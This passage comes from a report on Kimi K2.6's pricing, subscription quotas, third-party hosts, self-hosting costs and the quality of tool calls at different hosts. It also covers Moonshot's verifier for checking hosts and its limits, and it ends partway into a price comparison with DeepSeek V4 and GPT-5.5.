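The more expensive plans also included Agent Swarm, a mode in which the model divides a job among several copies of itself. At launch, Allegretto, Allegro and Vivace came with 50, 120 and 240 uses of it. By July, Moderato had Agent Swarm too, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6 Pricing for API and Membership* (2026). The July plans allowed two to eight copies to work at once, far fewer than the 300 that DeepLearning.AI gives as the model's maximum. All paid plans offered faster processing of agent tasks and let users publish a website with a database. Kimi Claw, a personal assistant agent, required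 Allegretto or higher.

The July page shows only the yearly-billing prices of $15, $31, $79 and $159, which makes the plans look cheaper than they are for anyone paying monthly. Kimi Code, the programming assistant, has no separate subscription, and Moderato was the cheapest plan that included it. The $20 entry price often quoted for Kimi Code is Moderato's monthly price of $19, rounded up. Customers who paid yearly got Moderato for $15 a month, charged as $180 in advance.

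Moonshot has since renamed the plans without changing the prices. As of October 19, new customers could choose Plus at $19 a month, Pro at $39, Max at $99 or Ultra at $199, according to Moonshot AI's *Membership plans overview*. Existing subscribers can keep and renew their old plans, so some people still have a Moderato membership.

### Kimi Code and its quotas

Kimi Code subscribers can use the service through programming assistants from other developers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Code membership guide* lists Claude Code and Roo Code among the compatible tools.

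According to the guide in April, subscribers could make roughly 300 to 1,200 requests every five hours, depending on the plan, with up to 30 running at once. Three hundred requests would cover seven of the 40-call sessions in the worked example. The five-hour window is rolling, so the limit restricts bursts of heavy use, and the allowance recovers as earlier requests become more than five hours old.

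Subscribers also had a weekly limit. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Code benefits*, as it stood in June, the quota refreshed every seven days from the date of subscription and unused credits expired, so a programmer who used little during a holiday week couldn't save the credits for a deadline the week after. Vivace, the top plan, offered 30 times the basic Kimi Code quota for about ten times Moderato's price, which made it better value for heavy users who could use the full quota.

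At some point, Moonshot switched from counting requests to counting tokens. A staff member argued in *Error code*, another forum thread, that this gave better value to people whose work benefits from caching. That is plausible for an agent that sends many small updates to a long conversation. The change is less favorable to someone who makes a few requests that each require pages of reasoning, because the old system counted a long request the same as a short one.

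The $99-a-month plan did not provide unlimited use. In *On $99 plan but ran out of quota in 3 days*, a subscriber complained about reaching the limit less than halfway through the week, though one complaint can't show how common this was. Staff replied that intermittent errors usually mean the user has hit the five-hour limit, while a complete block means the weekly quota is gone.

According to Moonshot AI's *Membership Benefits*, subscribers on the old plans still have a weekly limit, but those on the renamed plans don't. Both groups have a rolling five-hour limit and a monthly total that Kimi Code shares with the other membership features. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code Pricing Explained* (2026) still mentions weekly quotas in its description of Plus, but that text is probably left over from the old plans, because the benefits page describes the change in detail.

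Subscribers who reach a limit can wait, upgrade or pay for what Moonshot calls Extra Usage. The minimum top-up is $10, and the balance doesn't expire. Once a subscriber turns the feature on, work continues past any limit and Moonshot charges the balance at close to API rates. An agent left running overnight could use up a large balance, so Moonshot lets subscribers set a monthly spending cap, which is off by default.

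### When a subscription beats the API

Each session in the worked example costs $0.543 through the API, so the $19-a-month Moderato plan becomes cheaper at about 35 sessions a month, or fewer than two per working day. The table gives the break-even point for each plan and the price of one agent task for a member who uses the full allowance.

| Plan, billed monthly | Worked sessions that cost the same on the API | Price per agent task at full use |
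|---|---|---|
| Moderato, $19 | 35 | $0.32 |
| Allegretto, $39 | 72 | $0.26 |
| Allegro, $99 | 182 | $0.28 |
| Vivace, $199 | 366 | $0.28 |

Yearly billing lowers Moderato's break-even point to 28 sessions, and more expensive sessions lower it too. A monthly subscription breaks even after about 16 sessions with the extra reasoning that raised the bill to $1.17, and after nine or ten without any caching.

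It's unclear whether the plan's quota covers that many sessions, because Moonshot doesn't publish how many tokens a credit buys. If one of these programming sessions used about as many credits as a typical agent task, Moderato's 60 tasks would cost $33 through the API, compared with $19 for the plan. This is only a rough guide, since agent tasks such as building a slide deck could be larger or smaller than a programming session.

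Moonshot's advice to heavy users also implies that a dollar spent on a subscription buys more work than a dollar spent at API rates. The company says that upgrading usually costs less than buying Extra Usage. Moonshot has an interest in selling upgrades, but the claim is believable because many members never use their full allowance and so help pay for those who do.

A programmer who used Kimi Code on most working days was therefore probably better off with Moderato, and could move up a plan after reaching its limits. Someone who needed help with a bug once a week would have spent only about $2 a month on the API. The API was also the right choice for a company building K2.6 into its own product, since Moonshot AI directs business customers there and the membership's limits would interrupt service to the company's users. Unlike the membership, the API also let customers specify K2.6 by name.

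### Is K2.6 still on sale?

Existing API customers can still buy K2.6 as of early December 2026, almost certainly at the launch prices. Moonshot AI listed the same $0.95, $0.16 and $4.00 when it updated its price guide on October 26, and Artificial Analysis still shows the same input and output rates for Moonshot's API.

A membership no longer gives programmers access to K2.6, because Kimi Code now runs a newer model. Moonshot AI also plans to end API access to K2.6 by the end of the month.

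## Who hosted K2.6 on the first day, and what does it take to run it?

Once Moonshot ends its own API service for K2.6, users will need an outside host or their own server. At least five other companies sold access from the release date, April 20, 2026: Cloudflare, Novita, Baseten, Fireworks and Parasail. Running K2.6 privately takes about 640 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for large models. That usually means a server with eight GPUs.

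### Cloudflare's launch

Cloudflare offered K2.6 on Workers AI, its service for running models in its own data centers. Cloudflare's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.6 now available on Workers AI* describes the launch as a partnership with Moonshot. Developers could call the model through a built-in function in programs running on Cloudflare's platform, through Cloudflare's own API, or through an address compatible with software written for OpenAI's format. Cloudflare offered the full context window, which it lists as 262,100 tokens.

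Customers who moved from K2.5 had to change two names in their software. The setting that controls thinking changed from "enable_thinking" to "thinking", and the field that contains the model's reasoning changed from "reasoning_content" to "reasoning". A program that still read the old field would have found no reasoning to send back to the model during a task.

In August 2026, Cloudflare charged the same as Moonshot for K2.6. Its K2.5 prices also match, so it very probably matched Moonshot's K2.6 prices from the first day.

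Cloudflare converts these prices into its own billing unit, the "neuron", and gives each customer 10,000 neurons a day for free. That daily allowance is worth 11 cents, or about 27,500 output tokens from K2.6. However, Cloudflare requires a paid billing method for this model, so a free account isn't enough to try it.

### Why Cloudflare could launch on the same day

Cloudflare had served K2.5 since March 19, a month before K2.6 came out. K2.6 has the same architecture, so Cloudflare could put the new weights into a system it had already tuned. Hosts also seem to have had some advance notice, since Fireworks AI created its catalog entry for K2.6 on April 17.

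The K2.5 launch had taken much more work, because Workers AI had previously focused on smaller models. *Powering the agents* (Chen, Flansburg and colleagues) introduced the new system on March 19. *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* (Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov) gave more detail on April 16, four days before K2.6 arrived.

The first problem was fitting the model into memory. K2.5's weights take up about 560 GB, and an H100, a common NVIDIA chip, has 80 GB. Seven H100s would hold only the weights, so Cloudflare needed at least eight. Its own serving program, Infire, can split the model by layers, with each chip passing its result to the next. It can also split the calculations within each layer, so that several chips work on the same token at once, or place different experts on different chips. On eight H100s, Infire left more than 30 GB for the KV cache, the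 stored intermediate values that let a model continue a text without reprocessing it.

Cloudflare also put the two stages of answering a request on separate servers, because each stage holds up the other when one machine does both. Reading the prompt, called prefill, is limited mostly by how fast a chip can calculate. Generating the answer, called decode, is limited mostly by how fast the chip can fetch weights and cached values from memory. A prefill server reads the prompt and fills the KV cache, and then a decode server copies the cache and writes the answer. A load balancer estimates how many tokens each server is working on and spreads new requests evenly.

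After the change, the 90th-percentile delay between output tokens fell from about 100 milliseconds to between 20 and 30 on the same number of GPUs. Nine in ten delays were at or below these figures. A user near that limit went from about 10 tokens a second to between 33 and 50.

Prefix caching at Cloudflare works much as it does at Moonshot. Its session label is a line in the request called "x-session-affinity", which helps send each request to the region that holds the earlier conversation. After Cloudflare persuaded its heaviest internal users to include it, the share of input tokens that came from the cache at peak times rose from 60% to 80%, which halved the share that the GPUs had to process.

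Within a region, Cloudflare used Mooncake, Moonshot's software for moving cached values between machines. It lets any prefill server reuse the cached values from a conversation that another server processed, and it can keep those from older conversations on solid-state drives when GPU memory is full.

Cloudflare sped up decoding with a small "draft" model from NVIDIA that predicts several tokens ahead. K2.5 checks those tokens together and keeps the ones that pass. This suits agents because much of a tool request is predictable punctuation and field names.

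Cloudflare has since changed part of this system. In April, it was promoting Infire as a way to get more out of the same hardware. In August, Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* reported that the company's production traffic for Kimi and GLM, a rival open-weight family, ran on SGLang, one of the free programs that Moonshot recommends. It also said that SGLang offered the best performance on the market.

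The August post also reports that Cloudflare doubled the text its K2.6 servers could hold in memory, from about 686,000 tokens to 1.37 million, by storing each value in the KV cache in 8 bits instead of 16. That is enough for 15 agent sessions of 88,000 tokens instead of seven. Each request ran slightly slower, but the servers could handle 64 at once instead of 32, and peak output rose from 1,558 to 2,192 tokens per second. Cloudflare estimates that this saves roughly 30% per token. Scores on Cloudflare's tests changed by a point or less.

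### The claim of a 77% saving

Cloudflare says K2.5 cut the cost of one of its internal agents by 77%. The agent reviews the company's code for security problems and processes more than 7 billion tokens a day. It found more than 15 confirmed issues in a single codebase. Chen and colleagues estimate that a "mid-tier proprietary model" would have cost $2.4 million a year for the same job.

The figure comes from Cloudflare, which sells the service and calls the calculation "rough math". Cloudflare doesn't name the proprietary model or say whether the two models found the same problems. The total is still plausible. A 77% saving leaves about $550,000 a year, or 22 cents per million tokens, which fits Cloudflare's K2.5 prices if most of the input came from the cache and the agent produced little output.

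K2.6's input prices are about 60% higher, so the saving would be smaller, closer to 63% with the same number of tokens and the same proprietary model for comparison.

### The other hosts

Artificial Analysis named Novita, Baseten, Fireworks and Parasail as outside providers of K2.6 on April 20. Its list left out Cloudflare, so it may have missed others too. Microsoft added K2.6 to Foundry two days later, and NVIDIA, Databricks, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow and Doubleword have also offered it.

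Besides its own K2.6 listing, Microsoft Foundry has one called *FW-Kimi-K2.6*, which Fireworks runs. Under the terms of the Fireworks listing, customer data leaves Microsoft's systems, and Microsoft's commitments about where data stays do not apply. A business that chose Foundry for those commitments would need to use Microsoft's own listing.

Most hosts sell K2.6 as a "serverless" service, meaning that customers share machines and pay by the token. This is cheap for small users, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly guarantee capacity. Cloudflare offers a queue for work that can wait, and in its internal tests queued requests usually ran within five minutes. Customers can instead pay for a dedicated deployment, with GPUs that nobody else uses.

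Serverless access has become harder to find as newer models have replaced K2.6. Fireworks ended it on September 25 but still offers dedicated deployments. Vercel, which forwards requests to several hosts through one account, listed only Moonshot and Novita for K2.6 in November. After Moonshot's shutdown, Novita may be the only K2.6 host left on Vercel.

### What the hosts charge

Some hosts charge slightly less than Moonshot. The table lists prices from SiliconFlow, DeepInfra and Cloudflare, and Novita's price on Vercel. The last column shows the cost of the 40-call programming session from the previous section, assuming perfect caching.

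| Host and date of price | New input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | 40-call session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, October | $0.95 | $0.16 | $4.00 | $0.54 |
| Cloudflare, August | $0.95 | $0.16 | $4.00 | $0.54 |
| SiliconFlow, April | $0.95 | $0.16 | $4.00 | $0.54 |
| Novita through Vercel, November | $0.80 | $0.16 | $3.40 | $0.51 |
| DeepInfra, August | $0.75 | $0.15 | $3.50 | $0.49 |

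DeepInfra's price for new input is 21% below Moonshot's, but the session costs only 10% less because cached input, the largest item on the bill, is priced almost the same at both hosts. If DeepInfra's cache missed just 5% of the session's input, the bill would be about the same as Moonshot's with perfect caching. A customer who runs agents should therefore compare a day's actual bill at each host, as well as the price lists.

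Customers who can wait may get larger discounts. In August, Doubleword charged $0.66 for new input and $3.41 for output in real time, but half as much for batch jobs, which it could finish at any time within 24 hours. Batch jobs would have suited a company with a million old invoices to summarize, but not the 40-call session, which could have taken 40 days because each call depends on the one before. Doubleword has since withdrawn K2.6.

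### Running K2.6 on a private server

The download is about 594 GB, according to *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the supercomputer center Discoverer. Discoverer recommends at least 700 GB of free disk space and allows two to four hours for the transfer. A trillion 4-bit weights would take up only 500 GB, so some parts of the model probably use more than 4 bits.

The same guide mentions a separate 16-bit version of about 2 terabytes, but this is almost certainly a mistake, and running the model doesn't require that much storage. Moonshot AI describes K2.6's 4-bit format as native, and the guide later lists the 16-bit weights at 550 GB.

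The weights have to fit in GPU memory with room left for the KV cache. vLLM's recipe for K2.6 asks for about 640 GB in total and gives these tested or supported setups:

- eight NVIDIA H200s, with 141 GB each
- four NVIDIA B300s, using a version of the weights in NVIDIA's own 4-bit format, NVFP4
- eight AMD MI300X, MI325X or MI355X chips

Eight H100s also have 640 GB, but only just hold the model. Cloudflare ran K2.5 on them with Infire and said vLLM would have trouble even starting. An H200 server is safer because its total of 1,128 GB leaves several hundred gigabytes for users' conversations. Dell sells complete, compatible servers with H200, B300, MI300X and MI355X chips.

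Moonshot recommends three programs for running the model: vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers. The first two are the usual choices for a server that can hold all of K2.6 in GPU memory. Moonshot's *Kimi-K2.6 Deployment Guide* has an example command for each on a single server with eight H200 GPUs. Operators also have to turn on two Kimi-specific settings, one that lets the server recognize the model's tool calls and one that separates its reasoning from its answer.

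KTransformers is for people with less GPU memory. It keeps some of the experts on the GPUs and the rest in the computer's ordinary memory, where the main processor runs them. This works because K2.6 uses only a few of its experts for each token, but ordinary memory and processors are much slower than GPUs and their memory. Moonshot reports that a machine with eight NVIDIA L20s, which are less powerful than H200s, reads prompts at 640 tokens per second and writes at 24.5 when handling 48 requests at once. The 24.5 is probably the combined rate, in which case each user gets about one token every two seconds. Moonshot's example command limits the text in memory to 50,000 tokens, so the lawyer's 70,000-token contract would not fit.

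The same approach makes fine-tuning possible on fairly modest GPUs. Moonshot's guide describes a machine with two NVIDIA 4090 consumer graphics cards and nearly 2 terabytes of ordinary memory. It processed about 45 tokens per second using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. At that speed, one pass through 10 million tokens of company documents would take about two and a half days.

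### What a million tokens cost to produce

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, measures how quickly different chips run K2.6 in a benchmark called InferenceX. It treats K2.5 and K2.6 as one model because their architecture is the same. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* calculates the cost from the hourly cost of owning a chip and the number of tokens it processes per second:

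cost per million tokens = hourly cost per chip × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second per chip)

In May 2026, SemiAnalysis put the cost of owning a B200, the generation after the H200, at $1.95 an hour. In a test with requests of about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, each B200 processed 3,879 tokens per second at the most efficient setting, which comes to 14 cents per million tokens. The table shows how this cost changes with the chip, the number format and the speed at which each user receives the answer.

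| Output speed per user | H200, INT4 | B200, INT4 | B200, NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens per second | $0.41 | $0.34 | $0.14 |
| 60 tokens per second | $0.57 | $0.57 | $0.21 |
| 90 tokens per second | $1.00 | $0.93 | $0.35 |

Faster answers cost more because each chip serves fewer people at once. With 64 simultaneous requests, an H200 processed 1,175 tokens per second, and each user received 17. With four requests, each user received 91 tokens per second, but the chip processed only 384 in total, so a million tokens cost three times as much.

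Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* explains this with a mathematical model of K2.6 on a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips. To write 1,000 tokens, the rack spends about 868 milliseconds reading weights from memory, whether it is serving one user or several hundred. Each user adds only about half a millisecond for reading their own KV cache. More users can therefore share the same weight reads until calculation becomes the bottleneck, at about 870 users with 8,000 input tokens per request. With 25,000 input tokens, that happens at only 130 users, because longer texts need much more calculation.

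The choice of chip matters most when the chip has circuits for the model's number format. At 60 tokens per second, a B200 running Moonshot's INT4 weights was no cheaper than an H200, because its higher hourly cost canceled out its greater speed. Converting the weights to NVFP4, which the B200 has special circuits for and the H200 does not, cut the cost by almost two thirds. It also reduced the number of chips needed from eight to four, with less communication between them.

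No chip is cheapest at every speed. In SemiAnalysis' comparison of the B200 with AMD's MI355X, which uses hardware costs from July, the B200 costs $0.04 per million tokens at 38 tokens per second per user, against $0.10 for the MI355X. At 95 tokens per second, the MI355X is cheaper, at $0.24 against $0.29. The lowest figures need some caution because, for systems with separate prefill and decode chips, SemiAnalysis divides by only one of the two groups, which it warns makes them hard to compare with ordinary servers.

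Shorter inputs raise the cost per token sharply. For requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, SemiAnalysis estimates that an H200 costs $0.41 per million tokens at 45 tokens per second per user, and $0.50 at 61. With 1,000 of each, the estimate is $1.15 at 54. These figures count input and output tokens together, and output tokens, which take the chip longer, make up half of the short requests but only a ninth of the long ones.

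For the same reason, nobody should compare these costs with the API's $4.00 output price. At Moonshot's rates and without caching, a million tokens in the 8,000-to-1,000 mix cost:

(8 × $0.95 + 1 × $4.00) ÷ 9 = $1.29

The H200's $0.41 is about a third of that. Set against the $4.00 output price, it would wrongly look like a tenth.

### Renting a server instead of paying by the token

Most customers could not run K2.6 at SemiAnalysis' costs, which are for very large companies that own their chips and keep them busy. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200 Infographic 2* (2026) found that cloud rental prices in July were $7.80 an hour for a B200 and $4.71 for an MI355X. SemiAnalysis estimated that owning them cost $1.73 and $1.50 an hour that month.

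Renting can also change which chip is the better buy. Signal65 calculated that AMD's MI355X produced 42% more K2.6 tokens per dollar than the B200. Most of that advantage comes from the rental prices, since the figures imply that the MI355X was about 14% slower. At SemiAnalysis' ownership costs, the two chips would produce almost the same number of tokens per dollar.

The cloud company Spheron (2026) charged $4.22 an hour for an H200 in August. Running a server with eight of them all month would cost about $24,300, enough for nearly 45,000 of the 40-call sessions through Moonshot's API. To match the API's price per session, the server would have to complete about 1,500 sessions a day, or 15 for each of 100 programmers, weekends included.

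The server would also have to generate about 690 tokens per second around the clock. In the InferenceX test, eight H200s reached roughly that rate with 16 simultaneous requests. An office whose programmers all work the same eight hours would need about three times that rate during the day and would pay for an idle server at night. Such an office would do better to pay a host by the token, unless it has other overnight work for the server or must keep its code in-house.

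## Does the model work equally well on every host?

K2.6's performance varies by host, but the differences seem to be small. In tests by OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, Moonshot and four other hosts of K2.6 scored within about three points of one another. Earlier Kimi models varied much more, with some hosts matching Moonshot's API and others getting more than a quarter of their tool requests wrong. Many of the faults came from the software around the model. Moonshot released a set of tests with K2.6, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, to help hosts find such faults.

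### How the same weights can give different results

Hosts running the same weights can still pick tokens differently. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the host's software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. The temperature setting controls how often it draws an unlikely token, and the top-p setting excludes the least likely ones. In thinking mode, Moonshot's API requires a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. If a host uses a much lower temperature, the model may repeat itself while reasoning and never reach an answer.

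Reasoning text can also be lost between calls if a program doesn't send it back. The model then has a record of the commands it ran but not the reasons for them, and may repeat work or abandon a good plan. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* describes a related fault with K2.5. Some customers' programs sent an empty reasoning field, which the host's software inserted into the prompt as the word "None". The model treated the word as part of the conversation and called tools less reliably.

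A host may also convert the weights to another number format. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6 (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* labels DeepInfra's version FP4 (a 4-bit format) and GMI's and SiliconFlow's versions FP8 (8-bit). K2.6's weights are already 4-bit integers, so an 8-bit label doesn't imply heavier compression, but any conversion can introduce new rounding errors. Hosts can also compress the KV cache, which slightly reduces accuracy, according to SGLang's guide to the model.

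*Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports that OpenRouter saw no measurable effect on tool calls from quantization alone, though customers often blame it when a host performs poorly. OpenRouter more often traced the problem to the software that parses those calls.

Bugs in the KV cache are harder to notice. If the software misplaces a few stored values, the model continues from a damaged version of the text. A 200-token summary might still come out right, while a 50,000-token solution to a mathematics problem goes wrong halfway through.

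### How one malformed call can stop an agent

To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, with an ID, the tool's name and the details of the job. A program called a parser finds this request and passes it to the customer's software, which runs the tool. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains how this process failed with K2-0905, a version of K2 from September 2025.

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug and the model calls a tool to search the documentation for an error message. Kimi's format requires the ID "functions.search:2", but the model writes "search:2" because earlier messages, from a different system, used that style. The parser expects the tool's name after a period, so it discards the whole call even though the search itself is valid. The customer's software never runs the search, and the agent may stop without fixing the bug.

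Moonshot's own API avoids this fault by correcting the IDs in earlier messages before passing them to the model. It also has a component called the Enforcer, which prevents the model from calling tools the customer hasn't offered. vLLM had no equivalent at the time, so a host running the right weights on vLLM could still lack part of what made Moonshot's service reliable.

In its first run of Moonshot's tool-call test, vLLM produced 218 valid calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's API. The main cause was that the prompt lacked the closing marker that starts the model's turn, so the model continued the user's text instead of replying. After Moonshot and the vLLM tester fixed the prompt format, valid calls rose to 1,007. Another 318 calls still failed, some because the model called tools that the request didn't include.

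Even a rare fault matters when an agent makes many calls. Fireworks AI found that, under heavy load, K2.5 stopped in the middle of its reasoning about 1% of the time and never called the tool. At that rate, a 40-call programming session has a 33% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot's first testing tool, the K2 Vendor Verifier, checked only tool calls. The company extended it to the reasoning model K2 Thinking in November 2025 (Moonshot AI, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, 2025). But users also reported strange scores for K2 Thinking on general benchmarks.

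Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of those reports to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot responded by fixing the settings on its API and checking that customers sent the reasoning back. It then found a large gap between its own API and an outside host on another benchmark, and further tests showed that such gaps were widespread. The new verifier therefore has six checks:

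| Check | What the host has to do | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Enforce Moonshot's sampling settings | Settings that customers can get wrong |
| OCRBench | Read text in images, in a five-minute test | A broken image system |
| MMMU Pro Vision | Answer questions about varied images | Faulty preparation of images |
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems at length | KV cache bugs and damage from quantization |
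| K2VV ToolCall | Call tools when Moonshot's API does, in a valid format | Faulty prompts and parsers |
| SWE-Bench | Fix software as an agent | Faults that build up over a long task |

A host must pass the first check before moving on to the others. EvalScope, a free testing program, includes a version of this check, described in its guide *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*. The program asks the model to say "OK" and changes one setting at a time. The host passes if it rejects every wrong value and accepts every default.

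Moonshot published reference scores from its own API for three of the checks, presumably for K2.6: 91.0 on OCRBench, 98.4 on AIME 2025 and 78.8 on MMMU Pro Vision. The AIME score is an average over 32 runs of the 30 problems, or 960 answers. One mistake in a single run lowers that run's score by 3.3 points, but chance usually moves the 32-run average by less than a point, so a modest loss of quality is detectable. Moonshot does not state how far below its scores a host may fall.

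Moonshot's full test run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs each. A host can do that before a launch, but few customers would repeat it. The AIME check allows up to 98,304 tokens per answer, so the whole check could cost a customer as much as $377 at K2.6's price of $4.00 per million output tokens.

### How the tool-call score works

The tool-call check compares a host's decisions with those of Moonshot's API on the same requests. Suppose that out of 100 requests, Moonshot's API calls a tool on 50, the host calls one on 45, and both call one on 40.

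- Precision is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's API also made: 40 ÷ 45 = 88.9%.
- Recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made: 40 ÷ 50 = 80%.
- F1 combines the two: 2 × 88.9% × 80% ÷ (88.9% + 80%) = 84.2%.

The 45 requests on which neither called a tool don't affect the score.

No host can expect to score 100%, because the model's choices are partly random. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports that Moonshot's own API averaged 76% when retested on K2 Thinking, so Moonshot accepts any score above 73% for that model. For K2-0905, its API averaged 84% and the pass mark is 80%.

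A second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of the host's tool calls that have a valid format. Neither measure shows whether a call was sensible, so a host could score well on both even if its model searched for hotels in Rome when the user asked about Paris.

### Early access and the promised leaderboard

Moonshot also gives hosts early access to test models, so that they can check their systems before customers arrive. This is useful because bugs and instability at hosts are the biggest source of errors in model evaluations, particularly for newer models, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

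Early access can't prevent every problem. According to Oliva, vLLM and SGLang supported the original K2 from its first day, but it took weeks to get everything right. Some faults appear only under real traffic. When K2.5 launched, Fireworks AI's overloaded system sent some customers empty replies marked as successful, so their programs didn't try again. A private test with a few users would probably have missed this.

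Moonshot AI promised to maintain a public leaderboard of hosts' results, but it doesn't seem to have published one for K2.6. In November 2026, seven months after the launch, its post still described the leaderboard as a plan and gave scores only for Moonshot's own API.

### K2.6 results for named hosts

OpenRouter has tested K2.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on a version of TAU-Bench in which the model uses tools to help an airline's customers. It updates the scores over time, and one set included these hosts:

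| Host of K2.6 | GPQA Diamond | TAU-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 86.6% | 75.8% |
| SiliconFlow | 89.0% | 73.8% |
| Novita | 85.7% | 74.4% |
| CoreWeave | 85.8% | 72.8% |
| Together | 86.0% | No score |

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the gap between SiliconFlow and Novita is six or seven answers and could easily be chance. Moonshot has the highest score on the airline test, but it is only three points above the lowest. These results make a serious fault at any of the five hosts unlikely, though a fault that affects 1% of calls wouldn't show up in them.

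Hosts differed much more in speed. In late November, Artificial Analysis measured about 19 output tokens per second at Microsoft and 113 at DeepInfra. It doesn't compare the hosts' accuracy.

### Results for earlier Kimi models

Moonshot's last detailed results for named hosts date from November 15, 2025, five months before K2.6. The table shows schema accuracy for some of the companies that later hosted K2.6.

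| Host | K2-0905 | K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Novita | 100% | 96.5% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |
| Parasail | Not listed | 87.1% |
| Baseten | 72.5% | Not listed |

A host that did well with one model could do badly with the next. DeepInfra had a perfect score on K2-0905, but at its rate of invalid calls on K2 Thinking, about five calls in a 40-call session would be invalid.

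In Moonshot's tests, several hosts scored almost the same as the free serving programs. On K2 Thinking, vLLM reached 87.2%, close to Parasail and DeepInfra. On K2-0905, SGLang reached 73.1%, close to Baseten and Together. These hosts' faults probably came from the programs, which supports Oliva's explanation better than the suspicion that hosts were cutting corners.

All the hosts in the table passed the F1 test except Novita, which narrowly missed the mark with 72.2% on K2 Thinking. Three hosts outside the table failed more clearly. Groq scored 69.5% on K2-0905, although all its calls had a valid format. Chutes scored 68.1% on K2 Thinking and made 3,657 tool calls, compared with Moonshot's 1,958. Its score implies that it made nearly all of Moonshot's calls and about 1,700 others. Nebius scored 50.6% on K2-0905 and made 644 calls, compared with Moonshot's 1,274, so it must have missed more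 than 60% of Moonshot's calls.

OpenRouter also saw differences in ordinary use. Hosts of K2 varied in how often the model called a tool when one was available (Clark, 2025, *Provider Variance*). Another open-weight model, GLM-4.6, varied by host too. In an Epoch AI test, its GPQA Diamond scores ranged from about 80% to below 40% across 15 hosts, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

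### What the verifier can miss

The verifier is better at finding a host's mistakes than at catching deliberate cheating. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* includes 2,000 public prompts, half of the tool-call test that Moonshot used for K2 Thinking. A host could recognize these prompts and answer them with a faithful copy of the model while serving customers a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns of this tactic and concludes that no software test reliably catches a host determined to cheat. Moonshot's private prompts help only if the host can't tell that Moonshot is sending them.

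A newer method makes this kind of cheating harder. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it, after adjusting for the host's sampling settings. When a host swapped 10% of its replies, 200 requests were enough to detect it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The method wrongly flagged each honest host less than 7% of the time. The company tested it on Qwen and Gemma models. Anyone applying it to K2.6 would need to run the full model for comparison. The method also treats differences in numerical precision as legitimate, so it isn't designed to catch a more heavily compressed copy of the model.

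It may be rare for hosts to lower a model's quality on purpose. Clark writes that OpenRouter doesn't believe any of its hosts has done this, although OpenRouter depends on those hosts for its business.

A host's quality can also change after it passes a test. Cloudflare, for instance, moved its Kimi traffic to a different serving program and compressed the KV cache within months of the launch, so a test from April would be of little use in judging that system in August. Oliva describes how OpenRouter recalculates its ratings about every five minutes and sends fewer tool requests to hosts that perform unusually badly. In an early trial, this cut the error rate for tool calls on two GLM models from about 8% to about 1%.

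The SWE-Bench check is the closest of the six to a real programming job, but Moonshot hasn't released it because it depends on a separate test environment. Hosts can run SWE-Bench themselves, but Fireworks AI notes that Moonshot uses a custom setup, which makes the scores hard to compare. The missing check matters because Fireworks AI found that most tool-call failures appear only after several rounds of reasoning and tool use. K2.6 thinks by default, but Fireworks AI says the public tool-call test for K2.5 ran only with thinking turned off.

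The reference also comes from a company that competes with the hosts. F1 measures similarity to Moonshot's API, so a host that made better decisions about when to use a tool would score lower. The settings check also penalizes Fireworks AI's deliberate choice to apply Moonshot's recommended settings to K2.5 but let customers change them. Moonshot AI promoted its own API as better at tool calls on the same page where it announced the K2 Thinking results.

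There is little sign that Moonshot rigged the comparison. It gave perfect schema scores to several competitors, published much of the test and helped vLLM fix its faults. The more immediate problem is that Moonshot will soon shut down K2.6 on its own API. Hosts will still be able to compare their results with Moonshot's published scores and answers, but nobody will be able to ask the official version new questions.

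## Was K2.6 cheaper than DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 for the same work?

At April 2026 prices, K2.6 was slightly cheaper than DeepSeek V4 Pro and much cheaper than GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting. DeepSeek's smaller model, V4 Flash, cost far less than any of them. In May, DeepSeek made permanent a price cut that left V4 Pro several times cheaper than K2.6 for most work. Even after DeepSeek raised its prices in August, agents still cost less to run on V4 Pro than on K2.6.

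The size of these gaps depends on the measure. Price per token doesn't account for how much text a model writes, and some models write more than twice as much as others to solve the same problems. The cost to run a test suite includes that difference but not the cost of failures, so a customer would ideally compare the cost per completed task. SemiAnalysis calls cost per task, as opposed to cost per token, "the true north star metric".

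### List prices in April

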